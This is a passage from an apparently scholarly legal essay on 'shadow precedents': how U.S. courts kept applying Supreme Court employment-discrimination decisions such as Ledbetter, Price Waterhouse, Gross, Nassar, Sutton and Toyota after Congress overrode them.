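| When the company sets her pay (*Ledbetter* majority) | March 1, 2001 | August 28, 2001 |
| When she learns of the gap | September 3, 2004 | March 2, 2005 |
| With every unequal paycheck (*Ledbetter* dissent) | June 30, 2005, for the last one | December 27, 2005 |

Under the majority's rule, her claim expires three years before she knows she has one. Suppose the company had instead adopted a neutral-looking seniority rule on March 1, 2001, to hold women back, and laid her off under it in September 2004. The 1991 amendment would then give her 180 days from the layoff. She could still sue, even though the company would have discriminated on the same day and for the same reason.

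The *Ledbetter* majority dealt with the override in a footnote. It said that after *Lorance*, Congress had "amended Title VII to cover the specific situation involved in that case", and that the amendment applied only to seniority systems. It also cited the 1991 Act's stated purpose of responding to recent decisions by "expanding the scope of relevant civil rights statutes". By this reasoning, if Congress was expanding Title VII, it was adding something new for seniority systems, and *Lorance* could still be a correct reading of the text before the amendment.

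This relies heavily on the word "expanding." The 1990 bill had referred to "restoring" civil rights protections, and Widiss traces "expanding" to a Republican counterproposal. Congress made the change along with a related one, dropping provisions that would have applied the overrides to old cases. In *Rivers*, the Supreme Court had treated the new wording as a sign that the Act did not apply to earlier events. The clause also introduced a law that responded to twelve decisions, and it does not show which of them Congress thought were wrong when the Court made them. In *CBOCS West v. Humphries* (2008), the Court gave another override in the same Act a much broader effect.

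The majority had a better argument in the same footnote. Congress had not touched *Evans* and *Ricks*, which used the same reasoning as *Lorance*, and the majority said that they were "more than sufficient" to decide the case. Widiss concedes that the Court might have ruled against Ledbetter without *Lorance*. But it would still have had to explain why *Bazemore*, which also concerned paychecks, did not control. The majority's explanation used *Lorance*'s distinction between openly discriminatory and neutral-looking systems, a distinction Congress had rejected for seniority systems. *Lorance* was therefore part of the majority's reasoning, although it is uncertain whether the result depended on it.

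Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the 1991 Act had superseded *Lorance*, and that Congress had agreed with the dissenters in that case. She quoted the sponsors' memorandum and a Senate committee report stating that each application of a rule adopted with a discriminatory motive is a new violation. She would have treated each unequal paycheck as a new violation, as in *Bazemore*. Stevens, who had felt bound by *Ricks* in 1989, joined her.

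Widiss, who agrees with Ginsburg about the override, found a flaw in this evidence. The committee's 1990 report was about that year's bill, which contained the general rule. Ginsburg called the 1990 bill identical to the 1991 Act "in all material respects", but the Act was narrower on this point. The report therefore shows what the committee wanted from language that never became law. The memorandum is better evidence because it explains the text that Congress enacted.

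Lower courts had been citing *Lorance* for years by then. In *Lettis v. U.S. Postal Service* (1998), a New York trial judge quoted it on when a deadline starts to run and did not mention the override. The quoted sentence also appears in *Ricks*, so the judge could properly have cited that case instead. Congress had amended only Title VII, and the Seventh Circuit applied *Lorance* to a disability claim in 1997 and to an age claim in 2001, although the Senate sponsors had specifically objected to its use under the age law.

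### A second override, and a prediction

The House passed a bill to override *Ledbetter* within about two months of the decision, but a Senate filibuster blocked it in 2008. President Obama signed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act on January 29, 2009. Under the Act, an unlawful practice occurs "with respect to discrimination in compensation" each time an employer pays wages or benefits that result from "a discriminatory compensation decision or other practice". Congress avoided two problems that had followed the 1991 Act. It applied the new rule to four laws at once (Title VII, the age discrimination law, and two disability laws, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Rehabilitation Act), and it covered claims pending on or after May 28, 2007, the day before the Court's decision. But as in 1991, Congress described the violation in terms of the case it was overriding, this time one about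 pay discrimination.

While Congress was still considering the bill, Eidmann (2008), in *Ledbetter in Congress*, predicted that judges would keep applying *Ledbetter* to everything except pay. The Ninth Circuit had already relied on it in a housing case, and a Kentucky trial court had used it against a man who said his employer gave promotion opportunities only to women. Eidmann warned that a narrow override could be worse than none, because judges might infer that Congress had studied *Ledbetter* and accepted the parts it left alone. A House committee had written that it was rejecting the Court's "underlying idea" and could not "envision every fact pattern" in which the problem might arise. Eidmann pointed out that similar statements in 1991 had not stopped the *Ledbetter* majority, and urged Congress to put a general rule in the statute.

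Congress did not take this advice, and employees soon tried to bring other claims under the Act, arguing that an employer who refuses someone a promotion also lowers her pay. *Determining the Reach of the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act* (Los Angeles Lawyer, 2010) reports that several trial courts agreed and applied the Act to promotions, evaluations and job assignments. It adds that employees might now recover two years of back pay for discrimination that happened decades earlier. Deadlines exist partly to spare employers from defending such old decisions.

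The appeals courts were stricter. Harold Schuler, an accountant in his fifties, said that PricewaterhouseCoopers had refused to make him a partner because of his age, but he filed his charge more than 300 days after the firm passed him over in July 2000. In *Schuler v. PricewaterhouseCoopers, LLP* (2010), Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that the new Act did not make his claim timely. In employment law, he wrote, "discrimination in compensation" means paying people differently for similar work. Schuler relied on the Act's words "or other practice", but the judge thought they covered steps such as giving a woman a poor evaluation because of her sex and then using it to set her pay. He added that Congress had passed the Act to overturn *Ledbetter*, which "strongly suggests" that it was aimed only at the kind of discrimination in that case. In *Newport News*, the Supreme Court had declined to draw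 a similar inference from the history of the pregnancy override, but the 1978 text was more open-ended.

Later that year, Judge Fuentes reached the same result under Title VII in *Noel v. The Boeing Co.* (2010). Emmanuel Noel, a black Haitian aircraft mechanic, said that Boeing had promoted two white colleagues over him in 2003. He filed his charge in March 2005, well past the deadline. Fuentes reasoned that if Congress had wanted to cover more than pay, "it would have done so explicitly", and he described *Ledbetter* as superseded "in part".

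These rulings support Eidmann's prediction that judges would limit the override to pay. They are weaker evidence that *Ledbetter* became a shadow precedent, because Schuler and Noel would probably have lost even if the *Ledbetter* dissenters had prevailed. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg distinguished pay from promotions because a worker knows at once when an employer refuses her a promotion but may not learn for years what her colleagues earn. Fuentes quoted that passage and also relied on a 2002 Supreme Court decision that treated a refusal to promote as a separate act with its own deadline.

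A better test would be a discriminatory policy that an employer adopts once and applies for years. Eidmann described one such case, in which a woman challenged AT&T's refusal to cover contraceptives. AT&T cited *Ledbetter* to argue that she should have filed within 300 days of the policy's adoption, but the judge ruled for the company on other grounds. Since the 2009 Act mentions benefits as well as wages, an employee in her position might now be able to rely on it. A woman kept out of a training course by an old rule designed to exclude women would have a harder time if the course did not affect her pay. She would have to persuade a court that Congress had rejected the reasoning of *Ledbetter* and not only its result.

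## Mixed motives: one amended statute and its unamended relatives

The disputes over seniority and pay were mostly about how broadly an override applied within Title VII. In 1991 Congress also changed what an employee must prove under Title VII when an employer had several reasons for a decision, but it did not amend the same key words in other employment laws. Courts applying those laws then had to choose between the override and the old decision. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected both and adopted a test that was harder for employees to meet than either.

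Title VII forbids discrimination "because of" sex and the other traits it lists, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 uses the same phrase about age. The phrase is fairly easy to apply when an employer had only one reason for its decision. In a *mixed-motive* case, the employer had both lawful and unlawful reasons, and a judge must decide how much the unlawful ones need to have affected the decision.

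The strict standard is *but-for* causation, which means that the employer would have decided in the employee's favor without the unlawful reason. A decision can have more than one but-for cause. If a manager would have promoted a woman had she been a man, and would also have promoted her had she not missed a deadline, her sex and the missed deadline are both but-for causes. But if the manager would have denied her the promotion for the missed deadline alone, her sex was not a but-for cause, even though the manager counted it against her.

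### *Price Waterhouse* and the amendment of 1991

*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1989, arose from a decision of this mixed kind. In 1982 Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm. She had played a key role in winning a $25 million State Department contract, but the firm put her candidacy on hold. Partners complained that she was harsh with staff, and the trial judge found that the firm had not invented this complaint. Other comments were about her sex. One partner called her "macho", and another recommended "a course at charm school". The man who explained the decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress "more femininely".

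No opinion in the case won a majority. Justice Brennan, writing for four justices, thought that an employer acts "because of" sex whenever sex is one of its reasons at the moment it decides. He imagined two forces pushing an object, each strong enough to move it alone. Under the but-for test, neither force caused the motion, because the object would still have moved if either were absent, and he thought that could not be right. But Title VII also leaves employers free to decide on lawful grounds, so Brennan gave them a defense. An employer would escape liability entirely if it proved that it would probably have made the same decision without considering sex.

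Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that Price Waterhouse should have to prove this, but she read "because of" to mean but-for causation. She would have shifted the burden of proof to the employer only if the employee showed by "direct evidence" that an unlawful reason was a "substantial factor" in the decision. Stray remarks at work would not be enough, nor would statements by people who had no part in the decision. Justice Byron White also voted to shift the burden. Three dissenters, led by Justice Anthony Kennedy, would have required the employee to prove but-for causation. Six justices therefore rejected Kennedy's rule about the burden of proof, but only four signed Brennan's account of what "because of" means. According to Widiss, courts generally treated O'Connor's opinion as the holding.

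Congress responded in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 with two additions to Title VII. A House committee explained that "perpetrators of discrimination must be held liable for their actions". Under the first addition, an employee proves an unlawful practice by showing that race, color, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor", even though other factors also motivated the employer. This was close to Brennan's test and easier to meet than O'Connor's. The second addition cut back the defense Brennan and O'Connor had agreed on. An employer is now liable even if it proves it would have made the same decision anyway, but the court then cannot award damages or order it to hire, promote or reinstate the employee. The court can only declare that the employer broke the law, issue certain injunctions and award attorney's fees.

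### The same evidence under three tests

A hypothetical case shows why the choice of test matters. A company passes over a 58-year-old woman for promotion. The manager who made the decision emails a colleague that he marked her down for her sex and for two missed deadlines. The jury finds that both reasons weighed heavily in his decision, but thinks it equally likely that she would or would not have been promoted if he had ignored her sex.

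She wins under the motivating-factor test because her sex played a part and the company cannot prove that it would have passed her over anyway. She also wins under O'Connor's test, because the email is direct evidence that sex was a substantial factor, which shifts the burden of proof to the company. The burden stays with her under the but-for test, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

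The table adds two variations. In one, the company has records proving that another candidate would have won anyway. In the other, there is no email, and the jury infers the manager's motive from how he treated other women.

| Test | Email, outcome uncertain | Email, company proves same decision | No email, outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivating factor (1991 amendment) | Company liable, full remedies | Company liable, but no damages or promotion | Company liable, full remedies |
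| Substantial factor (O'Connor) | Company liable, full remedies | Company not liable | Company not liable |
| But-for cause | Company not liable | Company not liable | Company not liable |

Suppose the manager had written "her age" instead of "her sex". Title VII does not cover age, so she would have had to sue under the age discrimination law. Between 1991 and 2009, most appeals courts would have applied the overridden *Price Waterhouse* standard, usually in O'Connor's version. Since 2009, she would have had to meet the but-for test.

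### Two ways to read Congress's silence

After 1991 the lower courts had to decide which test applied to age claims, disability claims and claims of retaliation, in which an employer punishes someone for complaining about discrimination. Title VII bans retaliation in a separate section, which Congress had not amended either. Widiss found that courts almost always applied *Price Waterhouse* to age and retaliation claims, and sometimes to disability claims.

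In *Woodson v. Scott Paper Co.* (1997), the Third Circuit considered a retaliation claim. Courts had long borrowed the rules for discrimination claims when deciding retaliation claims, and the judges admitted that this practice gave them pause. Congress might have assumed that courts would borrow the new motivating-factor rule too, and so seen no need to mention retaliation. The judges nevertheless thought the amendment's wording confined the new rule to discrimination claims, so they applied *Price Waterhouse*.

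In *Parker v. Columbia Pictures* (2000), the Second Circuit instead applied the motivating-factor rule to a disability claim. It acknowledged that the 1991 amendment to Title VII did not expressly apply to the Americans with Disabilities Act. However, the two laws had nearly identical language on causation, and the judges saw nothing in the text or purpose of either to suggest that Congress wanted different standards. But six years later, another Second Circuit opinion suggested, without citing *Parker*, that *Price Waterhouse* governed disability claims.

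Congress's silence cannot settle this disagreement. If courts usually read two laws alike, a legislator who amends one may reasonably expect courts to read the other the same way, but if they read each law separately, leaving the other unamended looks like a choice. The House committee expected courts to read such laws alike. It wrote that they should interpret other laws modeled on Title VII consistently with Title VII "as amended by this Act", but its example concerned disability claims about disparate impact, not mixed motives.

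Disparate impact claims raised the same problem about related statutes. These claims let employees challenge a neutral practice, such as a test or a pay formula, that harms one group more than another, without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made such claims harder to win under Title VII by requiring employees to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity and to disprove the employer's business justification. Congress overrode the decision in 1991, again amending Title VII but not the age law.

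In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers in Mississippi challenged a pay plan that gave proportionally larger raises to junior officers. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the age law but held that *Wards Cove* "remains applicable" to them, because Congress had not amended that law. The officers lost, partly because they had not identified a specific practice that caused the disparity. The Court narrowed this ruling in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), where, as Widiss explains, it said it had kept *Wards Cove* only to show that older workers can bring such claims and must identify the practice they object to. An employer that defends the practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age must prove that defense.

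### *Gross* and the third test

Jack Gross was 54 when FBL, an Iowa insurance group, moved him out of his post as claims administration director. It gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had once supervised. His pay matched hers, but he considered the move a demotion. The trial judge told the jury to find for Gross if age had been a motivating factor, unless FBL proved that it would have demoted him regardless. The jury awarded him $46,945. An appeals court threw out the verdict because O'Connor's opinion required direct evidence and Gross had none.

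The Supreme Court took *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009) to decide whether employees with age discrimination claims need direct evidence to shift the burden of proof. It held instead, by five votes to four, that the burden never shifts in an age case. FBL first made this argument in its main brief, after the Court had agreed to hear the case, and the federal government had urged the justices not to decide it.

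Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, first noted that when Congress added the motivating-factor rule to Title VII, it "neglected to add such a provision" to the age law, although it changed the age law in other ways in the same Act. When Congress amends one provision but not another, he wrote, courts presume that it acted intentionally. This presumption applies the reasoning of *expressio unius* across two statutes.

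The presumption explains why the 1991 rule did not apply to Gross. By itself, it would have left *Price Waterhouse* in force for age claims, as the Court had left *Wards Cove* in force in *Smith*. But Thomas rejected *Price Waterhouse* too. The Supreme Court had never applied it to an age claim, he wrote, and trial judges had found it hard to explain the shifting burden to juries. He doubted that the Court would decide *Price Waterhouse* the same way if the question were new. He cited dictionaries that define "because of" as "by reason of" and concluded that an employee must prove that age was the but-for cause.

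Justice Stevens, in dissent, replied that every appeals court to consider the question had applied *Price Waterhouse* to age claims, and that even Kennedy's 1989 dissent had assumed it would apply. He called *Smith* "precisely on point". If the *Wards Cove* test still governed age claims after Congress had repudiated it for Title VII, he argued, then a test that Congress had "substantially endorsed" surely should too. He accepted that the 1991 amendment did not cover age. The dissenters therefore wanted to use *Price Waterhouse* as a shadow precedent. Gross would have been better off under that overridden decision than under the majority's new rule.

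Thomas answered the comparison with *Smith* in a footnote. In 1991 Congress had added motivating-factor claims and cut back the employer's defense. If *Price Waterhouse* had already made such claims part of Title VII, he argued, Congress would have needed only to cut back the defense. This overlooks the plausible explanation that Congress wrote the easier test into the statute to make sure employees could use it, since *Price Waterhouse* had produced no majority opinion and many courts followed O'Connor's stricter version. Stevens could not easily make this reply because he considered "substantial" and "motivating" interchangeable, though he rejected O'Connor's demand for direct evidence.

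### The textualist defense

*Gross* is easier to defend under textualism, the theory of interpretation that Thomas used. As the Congressional Research Service (2018) explains, the two main schools, purposivists and textualists, agree that Congress makes the law but disagree about how judges should respect its authority. Purposivists prefer the reading that best serves a statute's purpose. Textualists hold that judges should follow the enacted words, because only the words went through both chambers and to the president.

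The 1991 Act did not change the words "because of" in the age law of 1967, so a textualist thinks judges should give them their ordinary meaning. People who sue normally have to prove their case, and nothing in the age law relieves them of that burden. The House committee may have hoped that courts would read related statutes alike, but Congress did not vote on that. Reading them alike is not a fixed rule either. Thomas pointed out that the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the age law does not protect younger workers from policies favoring older ones, although Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes.

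*Price Waterhouse* itself also gives the majority some support. O'Connor and the three dissenters thought that "because of" meant but-for causation, and the same number of justices took Brennan's contrary view. Stevens wrote that the 1989 Court had rejected the but-for standard, but a majority clearly rejected only the requirement that the employee prove but-for causation in every case. A judge who thought the words were plain could reach Thomas's conclusion without relying on anything Congress did in 1991.

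The inference from silence is much weaker. Congress did not add the motivating-factor rule to the age law, but that omission does not show what "because of" meant in 1967, or that Congress in 1991 wanted older workers to face a harder test than the one courts were already applying. Its 1991 changes to the age law dealt with deadlines for suing and with Senate employees, not with proof of motive, so they are poor evidence that it considered causation in age cases and decided to leave the rule out. The textualist case has to rest on the ordinary meaning of the words and the usual burden of proof.

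### The hydra problem

Congress amended Title VII to get rid of an interpretation. In *Gross*, the Supreme Court treated that amendment as a reason to give the same words a stricter meaning in another law, and lower courts soon applied that meaning to more employment statutes. In 2012 Widiss compared the result to the hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off. A shadow precedent at least keeps judges tied to an earlier decision, whereas the *Gross* majority used the override to free itself from the earlier decision without accepting what Congress had put in its place.

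Under the majority's reasoning, Congress can prevent this only by finding and amending every law to which courts might apply a reading it dislikes. Widiss considers that unreasonable. In *Communication Breakdown*, she argues that calling the omission of a related statute a "choice" ignores how Congress works. She thinks judges should instead presume that an override also applies to similar words in related statutes.

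James Brudney, another scholar of legislation, agreed with her criticism but thought that her remedy trusted judges too much. Courts usually present themselves as faithful agents of Congress, but Brudney argued that when Congress overrides a decision, it shows that it no longer trusts the Court in that role on that subject. He argued that judges who interpret the override should therefore give less weight to dictionaries and general rules of interpretation, since reliance on them often provoked the override. They should look to Congress's own explanations, especially in committee reports, which he thought were usually reliable in this setting.

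Brudney's method would have helped Gross, because the House committee had written that related laws should follow the amended Title VII. But it would not persuade a judge who objects to committee reports on principle. Such a judge could use Widiss's presumption, which does not depend on the reports, although he would have to treat Congress's silence in the opposite way from how the Court did in *Gross*.

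### *Nassar* brings the strict test back to Title VII

Naiel Nassar, a doctor of Middle Eastern descent, treated patients with HIV at a Dallas hospital and taught at the university affiliated with it. A new supervisor at the university questioned his work and remarked that "Middle Easterners are lazy". Nassar arranged to keep working at the hospital without reporting to her, then resigned from the university with a letter accusing her of harassment. The supervisor's superior, angry that the letter had humiliated her, opposed the hospital's plan to hire Nassar, and the hospital withdrew its offer. A jury found that the university had acted at least partly in retaliation and had not proved that it would have done the same anyway. The jury awarded Nassar more than $3.6 million.

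In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court set aside the judgment by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, held that employees must prove but-for causation in retaliation cases. The 1991 rule lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin as possible motivating factors, but not retaliation. Congress had placed the rule in the section on discrimination, although other provisions it wrote in 1991 covered all unlawful employment practices. The majority added that Congress knew how to address retaliation expressly, as it had done in the disability law of 1990.

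Justice Ginsburg's *Nassar* dissent (Ginsburg, 2013) relied on other words in the same rule, which applies when one of the listed traits was a motivating factor for "any employment practice". Title VII calls retaliation an unlawful employment practice. She added that the Court had repeatedly held that punishing someone for complaining about discrimination is itself discrimination. The House committee had also endorsed a 1985 appeals court decision on mixed motives that judges had already applied to retaliation claims. Since 1992, the EEOC had read the new rule to cover retaliation. In her view, the majority had taken a provision meant to strengthen Title VII and used it to weaken the ban on retaliation.

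The majority's textual argument is better than the one in *Gross*, because the 1991 rule names the traits it covers and retaliation is not one of them. But the omission of retaliation does not explain why an employee should have a harder time proving a claim than under *Price Waterhouse*. For that, the majority relied on *Gross* and found no meaningful difference between "because" in the retaliation section and "because of" in the age law. Congress had copied the age law's language from Title VII, and the Court was now using its reading of the age law to interpret another part of Title VII.

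Trial judges must now explain two tests to a jury when an employee alleges both race discrimination and retaliation for complaining about it. Russell (2013) reported in *Details* that Ginsburg summarized her dissent in the courtroom, which justices seldom do, and ended by calling on Congress to overturn the decision.

### *Comcast*, *Babb* and the remaining statutes

The Court applied the but-for test to a much older law in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). Byron Allen, a Black entrepreneur, alleged that Comcast had refused to carry his television channels because of race. He sued under the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 that gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The mechanics in *Rivers* had relied on the same law. The Ninth Circuit had let Allen's claim proceed, reasoning that race need only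 have played "some role" in the refusal.

All nine justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the 1866 text requires a court to ask what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white, which is a but-for question. He added that Congress amended this law too in 1991, without a "whisper about motivating factors". The inference from that silence mattered less here than in *Gross*. The 1866 law has different wording and a separate history, and the Court had good reasons for its reading apart from the silence. Ginsburg joined this part of the opinion, although she had rejected the majority's inference in *Nassar*.

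Two weeks later, in *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), close attention to wording helped employees. The age law has a separate section for federal workers, which, according to the National Law Review, requires that personnel actions "shall be made free from any discrimination based on age". The Court held 8–1 that this bars any consideration of age, even if the final decision would have been the same. An agency that takes five points off an older applicant's score for her age therefore breaks the law, even if she would have lost by ten points anyway. But to obtain the job or damages, she must prove that age discrimination was a but-for cause of the decision. This rule is much like the one Congress wrote for Title VII in 1991, although Congress never added the motivating-factor rule to the federal workers' section. Justice Alito, as quoted by AARP, saw nothing unusual in Congress holding the government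 "to a higher standard than state and private employers".

Lower courts have extended *Gross* and *Nassar* to disability claims. The Second Circuit abandoned *Parker* in *Natofsky v. City of New York* (2019), and the Ninth Circuit abandoned its own motivating-factor rule that year in *Murray v. Mayo Clinic*. The circuits do not fully agree, since the Fifth Circuit still applied a motivating-factor test to a disability claim in 2014, five years after *Gross*.

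Appeals courts also disagree about which causation test applies when employees say their employer punished them for taking family or medical leave. A Labor Department regulation forbids employers to count such leave as "a negative factor". In 2017 the Second and Third Circuits relied on it to adopt a motivating-factor test. The Eleventh Circuit required but-for causation in *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* (2023), reasoning from the statute's text and the Supreme Court's decisions. *Communication Breakdown* points out that many state laws list age in the same sentence as race and sex, so a state judge who follows federal precedent may have to read the same phrase one way for age and another for race and sex.

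Members of Congress have tried to override *Gross* since 2009. The House passed the Protecting Older Workers Against Discrimination Act in January 2020 and June 2021, but the Senate voted on neither bill. Both would have applied the motivating-factor rule to age, disability and retaliation claims, with limits on remedies like those Congress set in 1991. Neither would have amended the family-leave statute, so if either had become law, an employer could have used the reasoning of *Gross* to argue that Congress had chosen the but-for test for employees who take leave.

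## Disability: mistakes after an override that named the decisions it rejected

Judges who kept using *Gilbert*, *Lorance* or *Price Waterhouse* could usually point to something Congress had left out of the new text. Congress left much less room for this when it amended the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) in 2008. It named two Supreme Court decisions, listed what it rejected in them and wrote replacement rules. If clear drafting were enough to stop courts from relying on an overridden decision, these amendments should have done so.

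### *Sutton* and *Toyota*

Under the ADA of 1990, a person has a disability if she has an impairment that "substantially limits" one or more "major life activities", if she has a record of such an impairment, or if her employer regards her as having one. An employee who meets none of these tests usually loses at the outset, however strong her evidence that the employer acted because of her condition.

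The twin sisters in *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.* (1999) applied to be United pilots in 1992. Both were severely nearsighted but had 20/20 vision with glasses or contact lenses. United turned them away because it required uncorrected vision of 20/100 or better. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that they were not disabled. Justice O'Connor wrote that courts must take account of *mitigating measures*, such as glasses or medicine, because the statute covers an impairment that "limits" a person now, not one that would limit her without treatment. She also noted that Congress had put the number of disabled Americans at 43 million, while more than 100 million needed corrective lenses.

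Three years later, in *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, Kentucky, Inc. v. Williams* (2002), the Court considered the claim of Ella Williams, an assembly-line worker with carpal tunnel syndrome. She could inspect cars for flaws, but wiping them with oil at shoulder height for hours hurt her neck and shoulders. The justices unanimously held that her trouble with such work was not enough to prove a disability. She had to show that her condition "prevents or severely restricts" activities of "central importance to most people's daily lives", such as bathing or brushing her teeth. Its effects also had to be "permanent or long-term".

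Under these rulings, people could lose the law's protection because treatment allowed them to keep working. *Explaining "Not Disabled" Cases Ten Years After the ADAAA* (Porter, 2019) lists diabetes, cancer, epilepsy and multiple sclerosis among the conditions that courts held were not disabilities.

### What Congress put in their place

The ADA Amendments Act of 2008 passed the House by 402 votes to 17 and the Senate by unanimous consent, and took effect on January 1, 2009. In it, Congress expressly rejected *Sutton*'s rule on mitigating measures, *Sutton*'s reasoning about people whom employers regard as disabled, and *Toyota*'s "demanding standard". Congress kept the three-part definition of disability but told courts to read it "in favor of broad coverage" and to disregard the benefits of medicine, hearing aids and similar measures. It also listed major life activities, including lifting,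 working and the operation of bodily functions. Someone with well-controlled diabetes can now rely on the disease's effect on her endocrine system to show that she has a disability, even if she eats, walks and works normally.

Congress made its largest change to the third part of the definition, on people "regarded as" disabled.

| | *Sutton* test | 2008 test |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee must prove | The employer mistakenly believed she had an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity | The employer took a prohibited action against her because of an impairment, real or perceived |
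| How severe the impairment must seem | Severe enough to limit a major life activity substantially; for work, to rule out a broad class of jobs | Severity does not matter, unless the impairment is both minor and expected to last six months or less |
| One of the *Sutton* sisters | Not covered | Covered |

Under the old test, one of the sisters had to show that United thought her eyesight substantially limited her ability to work. She alleged that United thought she was unfit to be a "global airline pilot". The U.S. Supreme Court answered that this was a single job, and that she could still work as a regional pilot or an instructor. The Court therefore never had to decide whether United had a good reason for its vision rule.

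Under the new test, she needs to show only that United rejected her because of her nearsightedness, which nobody disputed was an impairment. She could still lose if United proved that its vision rule was related to the job and necessary for its business. She would still fail the first part of the definition, because Congress made an exception for ordinary glasses and contact lenses.

### What Widiss read and what she counted

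Widiss (2015), in *Still Kickin' After All These Years*, used the citation service Shepard's to find decisions from 2013 to 2015 that cited *Sutton* or *Toyota*. She read "many of the decisions", looking for patterns and clear examples of mistakes. She did not report how many she read or what share were wrong, and she left out disability cases that cited neither precedent. Her study therefore shows that courts repeatedly made certain mistakes, but not how common those mistakes were among disability cases generally.

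She did count citations for each year from 2003 to 2012. Some of the figures, with the citations that Shepard's classed as positive in parentheses, are:

| Year | *Sutton* | *Toyota* |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 345 (92) | 313 (87) |
| 2008 | 286 (91) | 303 (76) |
| 2010 | 228 (82) | 218 (67) |
| 2012 | 131 (22) | 122 (11) |

Between 2008 and 2012, total citations fell by more than half. Positive citations fell by about three quarters for *Sutton* and six sevenths for *Toyota*. Widiss notes that this looks more like the pattern after an overruling than after a typical override. She thinks the steep drop may support her earlier advice that Congress should reject decisions by name. But the popular and legal press also covered the 2008 Act widely, so it is hard to tell how much the naming contributed.

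Many of the remaining citations were proper. Some judges were deciding disputes about events before 2009, and others cited the old decisions only to explain what Congress had changed.

### Where judges could reasonably disagree

Widiss separates plain errors from disputes about how far the override reaches. In Pennsylvania, for example, courts had always read the state's disability law like the ADA, but the legislature did not amend it after Congress amended the ADA in 2008. Several federal trial judges therefore kept applying *Sutton* and *Toyota* to claims under the state law. In one case, a judge found that a woman had adequately alleged a disability under federal law but not under state law. Iowa had not amended its law either, but its supreme court held in 2014 that the law could be read consistently with the amended ADA. Courts had disagreed in the same way about related statutes after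 the 1991 amendment on mixed motives.

Judges also disagreed about temporary conditions. When Congress rejected *Toyota*, it quoted the sentence about severe restriction but not the next one, which required a permanent or long-term impact. Congress put a six-month limit only in the "regarded as" test, and only for minor impairments. The EEOC inferred that a short but severe condition can qualify under the other two parts of the definition.

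In *Esparza v. Pierre Foods* (2013), an Ohio judge accepted that kidney stones requiring surgery and two weeks of recovery could be a disability. A Connecticut judge rejected a similar claim in *Mastrio v. Eurest Services* (2014), although the employee had needed two months of leave. The judge reasoned that otherwise anyone who fell ill and missed work would be disabled. Widiss disagrees with that ruling but concedes it does not clearly contradict the statute.

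### Plain errors

Other judges wrote as if Congress had never amended the ADA. In *Shaughnessy v. Xerox* (2015), a New York judge still required an impairment to be permanent or long-term and to severely restrict daily life. Some of these cases concerned public services rather than jobs. The new definition covers both, but Widiss suspects that the amendments had received less attention in the area of public services.

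The Tennessee case *Young v. UPS* (2014) shows how the old test could change the result. After a UPS employee hit his head at work, his doctor restricted his lifting, driving and bending. The judge called it "settled law" that an employer regards someone as disabled only if it wrongly thinks that person cannot do a job. The judge therefore counted it against the employee that UPS had honored the doctor's restrictions and that he himself said he had limitations. Under the 2008 test, the question was whether UPS had acted against him because of his injury.

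More often, judges who made mistakes about the "regarded as" test knew about the Act but thought it had left *Sutton*'s version in place. In *Morgan v. Goodwill* (2013), a Colorado judge quoted the new test, under which an employee need not show that her impairment restricts any major life activity or that her employer thought it did. The judge immediately went on to set out the old test, which requires the employer to perceive such a limit, without mentioning that the two conflict.

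Congress's drafting of this part of the Act may have made the mistake easier. Congress kept the old phrase "being regarded as having such an impairment", which fits *Sutton*'s reading, and put the new test in a separate paragraph. In its list of purposes, it rejected *Sutton*'s reasoning on the "third prong" of the definition but did not quote the test. Even so, a judge who had just copied out the new paragraph had already written down the correct test.

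Judges also relied on *derivative precedents*, lower-court decisions that rest on the overridden one. *Practical Tips for Interpreting Statutory Overrides* (Widiss 2015), a short guide for lawyers, compares *Sutton* and *Toyota* to the roots of a large body of other decisions. Congress rejected those two decisions by name, but it did not name the hundreds of rulings on particular injuries and illnesses that had grown from them. In *Morris v. Town of Islip* (2014), a man could not raise his right arm over his head, and his doctor had told him not to lift more than 15 pounds. The judge followed older cases that had found similar restrictions insufficient to establish a disability, and did not consider how the amendments affected those cases.

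A trial judge may hesitate to discard a decision of her own appeals court, which she normally has to follow, but she does not have to apply a reading that Congress has replaced. An Oklahoma judge recognized this in *EEOC v. Midwest Regional Medical Center* (2014), holding that Tenth Circuit precedent on the meaning of disability was no longer binding because it relied on parts of *Sutton* that Congress had rejected. Such derivative precedents are probably more influential than Widiss's examples suggest, since her search missed any judge who followed one without also citing *Sutton* or *Toyota*.

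### How a mistaken phrase spread

In *Baker v. Windsor Republic Doors* (2011), the Sixth Circuit correctly used *Sutton*'s "regarded as" test, because the dispute was over events before 2009, to which the amendments did not apply. But it wrongly added that a statute had abrogated *Sutton* "on other grounds", a phrase lawyers use when a later law has changed some other part of a decision. Congress had replaced the test the court was quoting.

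The remark made no difference to Baker's case, which fell under the old law. But the 2008 Act did govern *Wingfield v. Escallate* (2014), in which an Ohio trial judge cited *Baker*'s incorrect description as authority that the Sixth Circuit had "retained" *Sutton*'s test. The judge applied that test and ignored the new law.

Something similar happened in the Tenth Circuit. The Colorado judge in *Morgan* took the old test from *Johnson v. Weld County* (2010), an appeals court decision that relied on *Sutton*, and presented it as the rule "in the Tenth Circuit". In *Koessel v. Sublette County Sheriff's Department* (2013), the Tenth Circuit itself applied the old test to events after 2009. *Communication Breakdown* notes that once a court misdescribes an override, the mistake "can be difficult to stamp out".

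### How much the errors mattered

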